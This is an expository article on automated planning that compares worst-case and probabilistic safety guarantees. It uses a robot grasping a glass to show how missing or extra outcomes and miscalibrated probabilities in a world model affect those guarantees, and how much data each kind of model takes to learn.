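# Outcome Sets and Calibrated Probabilities: What a Safety Guarantee Requires of an Agent's World Model

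## What does each kind of guarantee need to know about the world?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out in advance which actions an agent should take to reach a goal. The agent may be a robot arm, a system that moves containers through a harbour, or a program working on somebody's files. To plan, it needs a *world model*, which is whatever it uses to predict the results of its actions. People can write this model by hand, or a machine can learn it from data. Anyone who relies on the plan will want some guarantee about how it turns out, and two kinds of guarantee depend on different parts of the model. A *worst-case guarantee* is a claim that holds whichever of the outcomes listed in the model occurs at each step. A *probabilistic guarantee* is a claim that the probability of failure is below a stated number.

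### States, actions and outcomes

A *state* is the model's description of the situation, and an *action* is something the agent can do in a state. In the simplest models, every action has exactly one result. Nau (2012), in *Planning Based on Model Checking*, gives two reasons to let an action have several possible results: grippers can drop things, and roads can close while a truck is on its way.

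The *outcome set* F(s,a) lists, without probabilities, the states that may follow when the agent takes action a in state s. A probabilistic model adds a distribution P(s′|s,a), which gives each possible next state s′ a probability, and the probabilities for one state and action sum to one. In the textbook *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2024), P(s′|s,a) is above zero exactly when s′ is in F(s,a), so the outcome set is what statisticians call the *support* of the distribution. Anyone who has the distribution can therefore derive the outcome set, but not the other way around. Ghallab and colleagues reject treating the listed outcomes as equally likely, because a planner with no information about the distribution has no grounds for thinking it uniform.

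Models of this sort normally make the *Markov* assumption, that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The modeller can still account for relevant history by including it in the state, for example by adding a counter for how often something has gone wrong.

Here is a small example. A robot stands in front of a glass on a table, and its one useful action is to grasp it. The grasp has three possible outcomes:

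- *held*, with probability 0.90: the glass is in the gripper;
- *slipped*, with probability 0.099: the glass is still standing on the table and the robot is back where it started;
- *broken*, with probability 0.001.

A worst-case planner uses only the names of the three outcomes in this model. It would produce the same plan if the probability of *broken* were 0.2 instead of 0.001, but it might produce a completely different one if *broken* were missing from the list. A probabilistic planner also uses the three probabilities, so its answer changes with them.

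### Plans that work whatever happens

Because the agent cannot know beforehand which state its first step will lead to, planners use a *policy* instead of a fixed sequence of steps. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state the agent may reach. The agent observes the state, performs the assigned action, and observes again.

How strong a promise can a policy make? The standard answer comes from a 2003 article by Cimatti, Pistore, Roveri and Traverso, whose definitions Baral, Eiter and Zhao (2005) restate in *Using SAT and Logic Programming to Design Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Planning*. Draw every state that the agent can reach by following the plan, with an arrow for each listed outcome. A state with no arrow leaving it is terminal. Then:

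- a *weak plan* has, from each starting state, at least one path that ends in the goal;
- a *strong plan* has no cycles in its graph, and every terminal state is a goal;
- a *strong-cyclic plan* may have cycles, but from every state in the graph the agent can still reach a terminal state, and every terminal state is a goal.

A strong plan never visits a state twice, so its length is less than the number of states (Nebel and Mattmüller, 2014, *AI Planning*). A strong-cyclic plan has no such limit. Their examples are hitting a coconut, where a hit may have no effect, and building a house of cards, where a failure can undo earlier progress.

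If the goal for the glass is *held*, there is no strong plan, because a slip returns the robot to its starting state and so creates a cycle. There is no strong-cyclic plan either, because nothing leads from *broken* to *held*. The best available is a weak plan. If an engineer swaps the glass for a steel cup, *broken* comes off the list of outcomes and "grasp until held" becomes strong-cyclic, though still not strong. The least probable outcome in the model was therefore the one that ruled out a strong-cyclic plan. If the requirement is "never break a glass", a worst-case planner with the original list can only leave the glass alone.

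The searches for strong, weak and strong-cyclic plans use no probabilities. To find a strong plan, the procedure on Nau's slides starts with the goal states as the solved set. It adds every state s that has an action a for which F(s,a) lies entirely inside the set, and repeats until the set contains the starting state or stops growing. In the glass example, the search stops immediately because the solved set is {held} and a grasp has a possible outcome outside it. For a weak plan, F(s,a) only has to overlap the solved set. The strong-cyclic search instead starts with all applicable state-action pairs. It removes those that can lead to a state the policy does not cover, or from which the goal cannot be reached, and repeats until the policy stops changing. A final pass removes pairs that make no progress towards the goal.

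The strength of the guarantee also depends on what counts as success, even when the outcome sets are the same. Ghallab and colleagues describe a harbour where containers come off a ship, wait in parking or transit areas that may be full, and leave through one of two gates. If either gate is acceptable, there is a plan that gets the container out in a bounded number of steps. No such plan exists if the container must leave through the second gate, and the safest policy is then to send any container that ends up at the first gate back into the harbour to try again.

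### Fairness

A strong-cyclic plan could in theory run forever, because the outcome set allows the steel cup to slip every time. Planners rule this out by assuming *fairness*, which means that an action repeated forever in the same state eventually produces each of its listed outcomes.

*Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2020) distinguishes two versions of the assumption. *State-action fairness* requires that, in any run where the agent takes an action in some state infinitely often, each listed outcome follows infinitely often. *Stochastic fairness* is the assumption that outcomes occur at random, with unknown probabilities that are all above zero. For goals of the form "eventually reach one of these states", the same finite-memory policies succeed under either version. Under the stochastic version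 they reach the goal with probability one, and that result depends only on which outcomes have nonzero probability. So "grasp until held" succeeds with probability one on the steel cup whether a single grasp works nine times in ten or once in ten thousand, but the average number of grasps needed rises from about 1.1 to 10,000.

For more elaborate goals, state-action fairness and stochastic fairness can lead to different guarantees. Aminof and colleagues give the example of a token that moves between three positions in a row. From the middle it goes left or right, and from either end it returns to the middle. A run that alternates strictly between the ends satisfies state-action fairness, since both outcomes keep occurring. If chance picks the side, a run that alternates forever has probability zero. A goal such as "at some point, visit the left end twice without visiting the right end in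 between" is therefore certain under stochastic fairness but can fail under state-action fairness. Aminof and colleagues found published algorithms that their designers had stated for state-action fairness but that are correct only for stochastic fairness.

The fairness assumption can also be false. Ghallab and colleagues compare an unreliable power button, which works after enough presses, with a broken one, which never works. A planner whose model lists "on" as a possible outcome will recommend pressing the button in both cases. They add that even a correct strong-cyclic plan may be unacceptable in safety-critical applications. A policy that may loop and a policy that goes straight to the goal can both succeed with probability one, but the difference may matter a great deal to whoever is responsible for the machine.

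### A number for failure

For a probabilistic guarantee the planner has to do arithmetic. The probability of one particular run is the product of the probabilities P(s′|s,a) along it. Adding up the runs that reach the goal within a given number of steps gives the probability of success by then. For "grasp until held" with the original glass, this comes to:

| Grasps permitted | Held | Broken | Still on the table |
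|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9000 | 0.0010 | 0.0990 |
| 2 | 0.9891 | 0.0011 | 0.0098 |
| 3 | 0.9979 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |
| no limit | 0.9989 | 0.0011 | 0 |

With no limit on retries, the chance of breaking the glass is 0.001/(0.90 + 0.001), or about 0.00111. This is slightly higher than the 0.001 chance for a single grasp, because every slip leads to another attempt. The chance of success therefore can't exceed about 0.9989, even with unlimited retries.

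The *horizon*, the number of steps over which the guarantee should hold, matters much more. If the robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking a glass on each grasp, and the grasps are independent, the probability of at least one broken glass in 1,000 grasps is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. To keep the chance of any breakage under 1%, the robot would have to stop after ten grasps. To keep it under one in a thousand across all 1,000, the probability per grasp would have to fall to about one in a million. Worst-case guarantees don't weaken over longer horizons in this way, because if no listed outcome can ever break anything, that is as true at the thousandth grasp as at the first.

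All of this assumes that the 0.001 is accurate. The usual test of such numbers is *calibration*, or whether stated probabilities match actual frequencies. For the robot, calibration means that about one in a thousand of all grasps with a stated breakage probability of 0.001 end in breakage.

The kind of uncertainty a probability represents also matters. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance in the world, and more data does not remove it. If whether a grasp slips depends on variations in friction too small for the robot's sensors to detect, the outcome of the next grasp is still uncertain after ten million recorded grasps.

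*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the agent's ignorance, and more data can remove it. A robot that has made only fifty grasps has probably never seen a glass break and cannot tell whether the true rate is one in a thousand or one in a hundred.

### Where the choice came from

In the early 1990s, planning researchers were already arguing about how much a model should contain. Goldman and Boddy (2013), in *Epsilon-Safe Planning*, a 1994 paper that went online much later, describe two existing approaches and propose a third that falls between them.

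The first was conditional planning, in programs such as CNLP, Cassandra and their own PLINTH. These planners assume that an action can have several possible outcomes, one of which will occur, and have no information about which is more likely. The plan branches at every such action, and each branch needs its own route to the goal. In the running example, a skier drives out to check whether the road to one resort is open and needs a second plan in case it is closed.

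Decision-theoretic planning, at the other end, requires outcome sets, probabilities and a *utility function*, a numerical score for how good or bad each state is. The planner then picks the plan with the highest expected score. For the glass, somebody would have to say how bad a breakage is compared with how good a successful grasp is. If a slip scores zero, grasping is worthwhile as long as a breakage is less than 900 times as bad as a success is good (0.90 divided by 0.001). Goldman and Boddy agreed that this approach was right in principle, but they objected on practical grounds, because earlier work had shown that turning planners' goals into utility functions requires human intervention.

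Their own proposal, *epsilon-safe planning*, keeps the probabilities but drops the utilities. The user supplies a number ε, and the planner looks for a plan that reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − ε. They took the idea from engineers of risky systems, who often cannot or will not write down a utility model and instead specify "a failure bound of epsilon over some period of use".

In the simple version, the planner multiplies the outcome probabilities along each branch, adds up the branches that reach the goal, and works next on the most probable unfinished branch. For the glass, it would start with one grasp, which succeeds with probability 0.90. The most probable unfinished branch is then *slipped*, and a second grasp there brings the total to 0.9891, enough for an ε of 0.02. For an ε of 0.01, it needs a third grasp. It can never meet an ε of 0.001, because the total cannot exceed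 0.9989. The multiplication is valid only if each outcome depends on nothing beyond the action's stated preconditions. A snowstorm that closes two roads at once would break this assumption, and Goldman and Boddy give a second version of the planner that relaxes it.

They expected the probabilities to make planning easier in practice, since the planner can ignore improbable parts of the search. The approaches conflict on this point. The epsilon-safe planner still counts *broken* as a failure, but it has no reason to work out what the robot should do afterwards. Ghallab and colleagues argue that in safety-critical work a very improbable outcome, such as a power failure on an aeroplane, deserves the same attention as a common one. Both positions seem reasonable, depending on the case. If a failure is tolerable, its probability can count towards ε, but the plan has to cover any failure that needs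 a prepared response.

Researchers formalized worst-case planning over the following decade. Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso, in *Strong Planning in Non-Deterministic Domains via Model Checking*, gave a procedure for finding plans that reach the goal whichever outcomes occur. Daniele, Traverso and Vardi, in *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited* (1999), then defined strong-cyclic plans in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. The 2003 article set out the weak, strong and strong-cyclic definitions that Baral and colleagues adopted. Baral and colleagues showed that a planner can find a strong-cyclic plan in time polynomial in the size of the state graph, although a compact description of a real problem can represent an enormous graph.

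The case for leaving out probabilities rests on accuracy as well as computing time. In a set of slides, Nau recommends outcome sets when accurate probabilities are unavailable, or when calculating with them would introduce inaccuracies. Ghallab and colleagues warn that, without detailed statistics on what actions do, planning with probabilities can produce misleading results.

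## Which errors in the model can each guarantee survive?

A world model can list an outcome that never happens, omit one that does, or list the right outcomes with the wrong probabilities. Each kind of guarantee tolerates some of these errors but not others.

An exact distribution fixes the outcome set, but an approximate one does not. A common measure of closeness is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Suppose the robot learns a model of the grasp that gives *held* 0.90, *slipped* 0.10 and *broken* 0. The true probabilities are 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001, so the total variation distance is only 0.001. Yet the model's outcome set omits *broken*, which makes it the same as the set for the steel cup. A planner that relied on this model would conclude that the glass cannot break and approve "grasp until held".

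An approximate distribution is enough to recover the true outcome set if we know a *minimum transition probability*, p_min, that every possible outcome meets or exceeds. If the total variation distance between the model and the true distribution is less than half of p_min, the model gives every possible outcome more than half of p_min and every impossible outcome less. The planner can therefore discard all outcomes below that threshold and keep exactly the possible ones. For the glass, with a p_min of 0.001, the model's error would have to be below 0.0005.

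### Listing too much and listing too little

Listing too many outcomes does no harm to a strong plan or to a claim that the agent never fails. The proof is short. Write F\*(s,a) for the outcomes that can really occur, and suppose that the model's outcome set F(s,a) contains all of them wherever the plan may take the agent. Then every run that can happen in the world is also a run in the model:

- The run starts in the same state in both.
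- If the run so far is one that the model allows, the plan chooses the same action in both, because its choice depends only on the state.
- The next real state is in F\*(s,a), so it is also in F(s,a), and the longer run is again one that the model allows.

An *over-approximation* is a model that contains every real run and possibly some spurious ones. If every run in such a model reaches the goal within ten steps and none contains a broken glass, the same is true of every real run. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) uses over-approximations to check software. Because of the spurious runs, a planner may reject plans that would have worked.

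The proof assumes that the agent can perform the action. If the gripper has jammed, F\*(s,a) is empty and therefore a subset of any F(s,a), but the run stops short of the goal. *Generalized Planning* (Bonet, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar result for plans that must work across a class of problems, and handles this case by assuming that the agent can observe which actions are available.

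Omitting an outcome can void both guarantees. If the model lists only *held*, "grasp once" counts as a strong plan, but it fails about one time in ten. If the model omits only *broken*, the claim that the robot never breaks a glass is false. Some omissions are harmless, for instance when the plan would still reach the goal from the missing outcome, but nobody can tell which ones from the model alone.

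*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) seems to recommend the opposite. It describes how to learn two models of an agent's actions from demonstrations. The "sound" model contains too few transitions, and every plan it yields works in reality. The "complete" model contains too many, so its plans may fail, but it has a plan whenever a real one exists. The sound model starts by requiring every conceivable precondition for an action and drops one only when a demonstration succeeds without it. If a robot had only grasped things with the light on, its sound model would keep "light on" as a precondition for grasping.

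Missing transitions are safe here because Aineto and Scala assume that each action has exactly one result. Deleting a transition therefore removes the action from that state, and the planner only loses an option. When an action has several possible results, omitting the whole action is still safe, but omitting just one of its results leaves the action available and can hide a danger from the planner.

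### Plans that retry have no safe side

Extra outcomes are also dangerous for strong-cyclic plans. For example, a model might list two outcomes, *stay* and *goal*, for the only action in state *stay*, when in reality the action always leads back to *stay*. The planner checks that the agent can reach the goal from every state the plan visits, finds the modeled transition from *stay* to *goal*, and accepts the plan. The agent then repeats the action forever. The broken power button in Ghallab and colleagues' comparison is an example.

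The proof for strong plans still holds here. The endless run *stay, stay, stay* is in the model, as it should be, but the planner ignored it as unfair. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a strong plan, which reaches the goal on all runs, from a strong-cyclic plan, which has to do so only on the fair ones (FOND stands for "fully observable non-deterministic"). An imaginary outcome makes the fairness assumption false, because it never occurs however often the agent tries. A strong-cyclic plan also requires that from *every* state the agent may reach, *some* path leads to the goal. Extra outcomes can only make the "every state" part harder to satisfy, but they can satisfy the "some path" part with a path that doesn't exist.

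Simplifying a model can easily introduce this error. Bonet and colleagues describe a counter X that starts above zero, an action that lowers it by one, and the goal X = 0. To find a plan that works for every starting value, they keep only two abstract states, "X > 0" and "X = 0". Lowering the counter from "X > 0" can then lead to either state, because the abstract model doesn't record how large X is. "Keep lowering X while it is positive" is a strong-cyclic plan in the abstract model, and it works on this counter. But the same abstract model also fits a counter that the action raises whenever X is exactly 5. Starting from 7, that counter goes 6, 5, 6, 5 and so on, and never reaches zero.

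The paper's solution is to add a *trajectory constraint*, a statement about whole runs that the outcome sets cannot express. Here the constraint is that a counter that the agent lowers infinitely often and raises only finitely often will reach zero infinitely often. The paper proves that a plan that reaches the goal on every run satisfying the constraint in the abstract model also does so in each concrete problem. This restores the safe direction, but somebody still has to check that the real system obeys the constraint, and the counter that rises at 5 violates it.

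Rodriguez and colleagues let the modeller state fairness separately for each action. A designer could treat the grasp as fair and the power button as *adversarial*, meaning that the planner may not assume any particular outcome will ever occur. Fairness can also be conditional, so that an action eventually produces all its outcomes provided that certain other actions occur only finitely often. For example, a robot that keeps removing blocks from a pile will clear it, as long as it doesn't also keep putting blocks back. An earlier test by Srivastava and colleagues checks plans that count down in this way, using the plan's graph. It repeatedly deletes any arrow where the plan lowers a quantity that no path back to that arrow raises, and accepts the plan if no cycles are left.

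### Separating "may happen" from "must be possible"

A more general remedy is to keep two lists per action. The *may* list contains everything that might be an outcome, and the *must* list contains only outcomes that are certainly possible. The true outcome set includes everything on the must list and nothing outside the may list. *Labelled transition systems as a Stone space* credits Larsen and Thomsen with such models, called *modal transition systems*. *Abstract Model Repair* (2015) uses a version in which every must-transition is also a may-transition. An action can have several must-outcomes, but only one can follow a given attempt, so "must" doesn't mean that the outcome occurs every time.

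With two lists, a check can have three results. *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) gives the rule for claims about all possible next states. Applied to the claim "after a grasp, the glass is intact", it works like this:

- The claim is true if the glass is intact in every outcome on the may list.
- It is false if *broken* is on the must list.
- It is undecided if *broken* is on the may list only.

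The same lists repair the test for strong-cyclic plans. The planner should follow may-outcomes to find every state the agent could reach, then require a path from each of those states to the goal that uses only must-outcomes. A plan that passes is also strong-cyclic in the real world. By the same step-by-step argument as before, any state the agent really reaches can be reached through may-outcomes, and every outcome on the path from there to the goal is really possible. For the steel cup, the may list is *held* and *slipped* and the must list needs only *held*, so "grasp until held" passes. For an untested power button, the may list includes "on" but the must list does not, so the planner rejects "press until on".

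The must list still depends on a good description of the state. If the button worked last week, "on" was a possible outcome then. To include that outcome in today's must list, the modeller has to assume that nothing relevant has changed since.

### How small errors add up over a fixed number of steps

A wrong number doesn't affect any of the checks so far, but it changes a stated probability of failure by an amount that depends on the horizon. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show how to derive this amount using the *overlap* of two distributions, which is the sum over all outcomes of the smaller of the two probabilities. For the true grasp and the model that omits *broken*, the overlap is 0.90 + 0.099 + 0 = 0.999. The overlap equals one minus the total variation distance.

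Let ε be the largest total variation distance between the model and the world for any action the plan uses, and compare where the agent is after each step.

1. At the start, the agent is in the same state in the model and in the world, so the overlap is 1.
2. Each step keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap, because from any shared state the two distributions over next states overlap by at least that much.
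3. After H steps, the overlap is therefore at least (1 − ε)^H.
4. Treat failure as a state that the agent can't leave. The probability of failing within H steps is then the probability of being in that state at step H. The model and the world can differ on it by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^H, which is never more than Hε.

For the stated probability of failure to be right to within 0.001 over 1,000 steps, the model's error at each step, ε, must be at most one millionth. Over a million steps, ε must be at most one billionth.

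The error can be as large as the bound allows. Suppose that the robot makes 1,000 grasps using the model that omits *broken*. Under that model, the probability of a breakage is zero. The true probability is about 63%, so the error exactly equals the bound with ε = 0.001. Lobel and Parr use a pair of models with the same structure to show that their result can't be improved. In one model, the agent stays in a good state forever, and in the other, it has a small chance at each step of moving permanently into a bad state.

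Their result improves on the original *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 to bound the error in an agent's expected total reward. The older bound in effect counts another ε of misplaced probability at every step, even after all the probability has been misplaced. If an agent can earn up to 1 per step, and each step counts for 99.9% as much as the one before, the most it can earn is 1,000. For an ε of 0.001, the older bound permits an error of 999, which makes it nearly useless, while Lobel and Parr's permits about 500. For very small ε, the two bounds agree. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this that further progress has to come from training models with a better objective, not from a cleverer analysis of the same errors.

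The bound is a worst case, though, and many errors of the same size matter far less. Suppose the model gives *held* 0.901 and *slipped* 0.098, and has *broken* right at 0.001. The total variation distance is again 0.001, but the probability that "grasp until held" ends in a breakage changes negligibly, from 0.001110 to 0.001109. If the misplaced 0.001 goes to *broken* instead, the stated probability of a breakage roughly doubles. Both errors have the same total variation distance, so a designer who knows only ε has to plan for the worse one.

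When an outcome set has gaps, the worst-case guarantee no longer holds, but the same arithmetic can still give a probabilistic one. If someone can show that the missing outcomes have a combined probability of at most ε at each step, then a strong plan that takes at most H steps fails with probability at most Hε.

### What happens without a horizon

As H grows, Hε eventually exceeds 1 and the bound becomes empty, and the true error can also approach 1. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate this with someone who tosses a coin repeatedly and wants to know the probability of ever getting heads. It is 1 if heads has any chance, and 0 otherwise. Suppose heads has a probability of one in a million. The chance of seeing it is about 0.1% in 1,000 tosses, about 63% in a million tosses, and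 1 with no limit on tosses. A model that gives heads zero probability is therefore off by one in a million for a single toss, but off by 1 for unlimited tosses. Kueffner and colleagues point out that no finite number of tails can rule out heads, so finite data can't support this kind of guarantee without a further assumption.

Mathematicians knew of the problem from *stochastic games*, in which players' moves and chance together determine the next state. Solan (2000), in *Continuity of the Value in Stochastic Games*, gives an example with two states, where the first pays 0 per day and the second pays 1. If the game never leaves the first state, the long-run average payoff is 0. If it leaves with probability 1/n each day and then stays in the second state, the long-run average is 1, however large n is. Discounted payoffs do not jump like this, because the distant future counts for almost nothing.

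The jump can also reverse the trend that precedes it. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) considers a state from which, at each step, the agent succeeds with probability p, fails for good with probability p², and otherwise stays where it is. For p above zero, the chance of eventual success is p/(p + p²), or 1/(1 + p), which is about 91% when p is 0.1 and about 99.9% when p is 0.001. The chance approaches 100% as p shrinks, but drops to 0% when p reaches zero.

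A change in the outcome set causes a jump only if the model has a part that the agent would never leave if a tiny probability were exactly zero. A robot that clears tables indefinitely meets this condition. If each grasp has the same nonzero chance of breaking a glass, the robot will eventually break one, so removing *broken* from the model moves the probability of an eventual breakage from 1 to 0. For "grasp until held" on one glass, the same removal lowers that probability only from 0.00111 to 0, because the robot soon holds the glass and stops.

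Attempts to compare or simplify models are fragile in the same way. Two states are *bisimilar* if they look alike and have the same probabilities of moving to states that are themselves indistinguishable, so an observer can never tell them apart. The *bisimilarity distance* measures how differently two states behave. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains*, note that a tiny change in one transition probability can make this distance jump, which is a problem when the probabilities are estimated from experiments. They define a stricter, robust form of bisimilarity that rules out such jumps. Fatmi and Kiefer (2026), in *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, determine exactly when the distance is continuous and find that checking this takes little computation beyond that needed for the distance itself. *Perturbation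 equivalence in labelled Markov chains* (2026) studies pairs of states that remain equivalent under every change to the probabilities that adds no new transitions. It shows that states that remain equivalent under arbitrarily small changes of this kind also remain equivalent under larger ones.

### Why the right outcome set removes the jump

The proviso about new transitions also matters for long-run probabilities. Solan proves that if a sequence of models converges to the true model, and every model in the sequence has the same support as the true one (it gives positive probability to the same transitions), then the long-run values converge to the true value.

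In the glass example, the probability that "grasp until held" ends in a breakage is b/(h + b), where b is the probability of *broken* and h the probability of *held*. Suppose the model has both numbers right to within a factor of 1.1. The numerator and denominator are then each wrong by at most a factor of 1.1, so the result is wrong by at most a factor of 1.21. If the model's figure is 0.00111, the true one is at most about 0.00134. This bound doesn't depend on the number of grasps. It does require that the same probabilities be zero in both models, because multiplying zero by any factor can't give 0.001.

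For larger models, a theorem by Freidlin and Wentzell serves the same purpose. It expresses the probability of leaving a set of states at a particular exit as a fraction whose numerator and denominator are sums of products of transition probabilities, with no minus signs. Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, uses the theorem to quantify Solan's result. Two models are *structurally equivalent* if they have the same support everywhere. If two such models have |S| states and their corresponding transition probabilities are within a factor of 1 + r of each other, their long-run probabilities differ by at most (1 + r)^(2|S|) − 1. For small errors, r is roughly the largest absolute error divided by the smallest positive transition probability. Chatterjee also uses a two-state example much like Solan's to show that the condition on the support is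 necessary in general.

Continuity still allows a small error in the transition probabilities to change the answer a lot. In a model with 100 states whose rarest transition has probability 0.001, Chatterjee's bound guarantees an answer within 0.001 only if every transition probability is right to within about 0.000000005. Some of that strictness comes from slack in the bound, but not all of it. Chatterjee gives the example of a walker on a line who steps left or right with equal probability until reaching one of the two ends. Starting from the middle, the walker has a 50% chance of finishing at the left end. If the line has 100 steps on each side and the true probability of stepping left is 0.501 instead of 0.5, that chance rises to about 60%, even though both models have the same outcome sets.

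Chatterjee argues that it is often realistic to assume the support is known, because engineers usually know which variables of a system may change at a given point and have to estimate only how often they do. Meggendorfer and colleagues make a similar case. They work with *robust* models, which contain a set of candidate distributions for each action, and require all the candidates for an action to have the same support. They show that knowing p_min is enough to reduce the problem to this case. Kueffner and colleagues call a model with known support and unknown probabilities a "grey box", as opposed to a "black box", where the support is also unknown. The argument is convincing for a communication protocol or a board game, where the rules fix what can happen. It is much less convincing for a robot in a kitchen, where the designer may not have thought of how the glass will break.

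The table sets each error against each guarantee. Here ε is the largest total variation distance at any step, and H is the horizon.

| Error in the model | Strong plan, or "never fails" | Strong-cyclic plan | Probability of failure within H steps | Probability of failure with no horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra outcome | Still holds, if the plan's actions are available | May never reach the goal | Wrong by at most Hε | Can jump between 0 and 1 |
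| Missing outcome | Can be false | Can be false | Wrong by at most Hε | Can jump between 0 and 1 |
| Right outcomes, wrong numbers | Still holds | Still holds, but may need far more attempts | Wrong by at most Hε | Changes without jumps, but can be very sensitive in large models |

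## Which is easier to learn from observations?

An agent can learn an outcome set by trying an action many times and noting what happens. To learn a distribution, it also has to find out how often each outcome happens. For the glass, the agent needs a few thousand grasps to see every outcome and a few hundred thousand to measure the chance of a breakage. This comparison can mislead, because a guarantee rarely needs an accurate measurement of a risk, and no number of trials can show by itself that a list of outcomes is complete.

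### Seeing every outcome, and measuring how often each occurs

If an outcome has probability p on each independent trial, the chance of not seeing it in n trials is (1 − p)^n. For *broken*, with p = 0.001, it takes 2,995 grasps to have at least a 95% chance of seeing one or more broken glasses.

To learn the whole outcome set, the robot has to see all k outcomes. If the rarest has probability p_min, the cost follows in three steps:

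1. Each outcome stays unseen with probability at most (1 − p_min)^n, which is at most e^(−n·p_min).
2. The chance that at least one of the k outcomes stays unseen is at most k times that.
3. Let δ be the chance of an incomplete list that the designer will accept. Setting k·e^(−n·p_min) = δ and solving for n gives n = ln(k/δ)/p_min.

With three outcomes and a δ of 5%, the formula gives about 4,100 grasps. This is more than 3,000 because the formula treats all three outcomes as if they were as rare as *broken*. Cutting δ from 5% to one in a million takes less than four times as many grasps. Rarity increases the number faster, because an outcome half as likely takes twice as many trials to find.

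*Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer, 2020) gives the standard result that learning a distribution over k outcomes to within a total variation distance of ε takes on the order of k/ε² samples, and that no method can do better in general. After n samples, the observed frequency of an outcome with probability p is typically off by about √(p/n). The total variation distance is half the sum of these errors, and it is largest, at about ½√(k/n), when all k outcomes are equally likely. Setting this equal to ε and solving for n gives roughly k/(4ε²), so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

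Whether the outcome set or the distribution takes more grasps to learn therefore depends on ε. With three outcomes, learning the distribution to within a distance of 0.1 takes only about 75 grasps, but a robot that stops there has a 93% chance of never having seen a glass break. Learning it to within about 0.014 takes the same 4,100 grasps as the outcome set, and learning it to within 0.001 takes about 750,000. Distributions learned from 4,100 grasps or fewer are no use for judging breakages, since an error of 0.014 is fourteen times the probability of a breakage.

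Estimating the distribution is also an inefficient way to learn the outcome set. As the previous section showed, a model within half of p_min of the truth is enough to recover the set, but by the same formula, reaching that accuracy could take three million grasps. Recording which outcomes occur takes about 4,100 grasps.

The comparison is fairer if both models have the same tolerance. Suppose the list may omit outcomes whose combined probability is at most ε. Any particular group of outcomes with a combined probability above ε goes unseen in n trials with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, and k outcomes form at most 2^k groups. So n = (k·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε trials are enough. This number grows with 1/ε, while the number needed to learn the distribution grows with 1/ε². For example, suppose a strong plan of up to 1,000 steps should fail less than once in a thousand runs. By the Hε bound, ε has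 to be one in a million. For each action with three outcomes, learning a nearly complete list then takes about 5 million trials, and learning a distribution of the same accuracy takes about 750 billion.

These figures are for one action in one state. If a model covers 10,000 pairs of states and actions, with three outcomes each and the same p_min of 0.001, a 95% chance of getting every outcome set right requires about 13,300 trials per pair, or 133 million in all. Most of that increase comes from the number of pairs, because the higher confidence needed for each pair only triples the number of trials per pair.

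### Limiting a risk costs far less than measuring it

If the robot breaks one glass per thousand grasps on average, it takes about 384,000 grasps to measure the chance of a breakage to within 10% of its true value, with 95% confidence. In a test that produces m breakages on average, the actual number falls within 1.96·√m of m about 95% of the time, and this margin is 10% of m when m is about 384. Seeing at least one breakage, with the same 95% confidence, takes only about 3,000 grasps, or 128 times fewer.

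A guarantee of the form "breaks a glass less than once in a thousand grasps" requires only an upper limit on the risk rather than this measurement. Suppose the robot makes 3,000 grasps and breaks nothing. If the true risk were above 0.001, the chance of seeing no breakages would have been less than 5%, so 0.001 is a 95% upper limit on the risk. In general, the limit after n trials without a breakage is about 3/n, because ln 20 is close to 3. If the robot does break a glass, the test can still establish the same limit with more grasps, about 4,740 in total for one breakage and 6,300 for two.

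To have a good chance of passing, the robot must be much safer than the limit. If its true risk is exactly 0.001, it will break something in 95% of 3,000-grasp tests. If its true risk is 0.0001, it has a 74% chance of completing the test without a breakage. A designer who can accept a looser limit doesn't have to loosen it much. Six breakages in 6,000 grasps put the upper limit just under 0.002, about twice the observed rate.

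Finding a rare outcome and putting an upper limit on its probability both take about 3/p trials. Outcome sets are much easier to learn than probabilities only when someone needs the probability itself, as when a planner chooses between two grips with risks of 0.0010 and 0.0011. Even after 800,000 grasps with each grip, a standard comparison would miss the difference about half the time.

### No finite record completes the list

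After a million grasps without a breakage, the robot still can't remove *broken* from its outcome set. If a glass breaks once in a billion grasps, a million clean grasps have a probability of 99.9%, so the record would usually look the same as an unbreakable glass's. A longer record couldn't rule out breakage either, because the true probability could be smaller still. Discarding unseen outcomes will therefore be a mistake whenever the true probability is small enough but not zero, yet a learner has to discard some outcomes to learn an outcome set at all.

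Assuming a p_min removes the problem by ruling out such small probabilities. It also makes k unnecessary, since at most 1/p_min outcomes can each have a probability of p_min or more. With a p_min of 0.001, the robot needs about 9,900 grasps to be 95% sure its list is complete, even without knowing k.

The confidence level depends on the assumed p_min, and the robot gets no warning if that value is wrong. Suppose the designer assumes a p_min of 0.001, but the glass actually breaks once in 10,000 grasps. After the 4,100 grasps that the formula requires, there is a 66% chance that the robot has never broken a glass, yet it will still report 95% confidence that its list of outcomes is complete.

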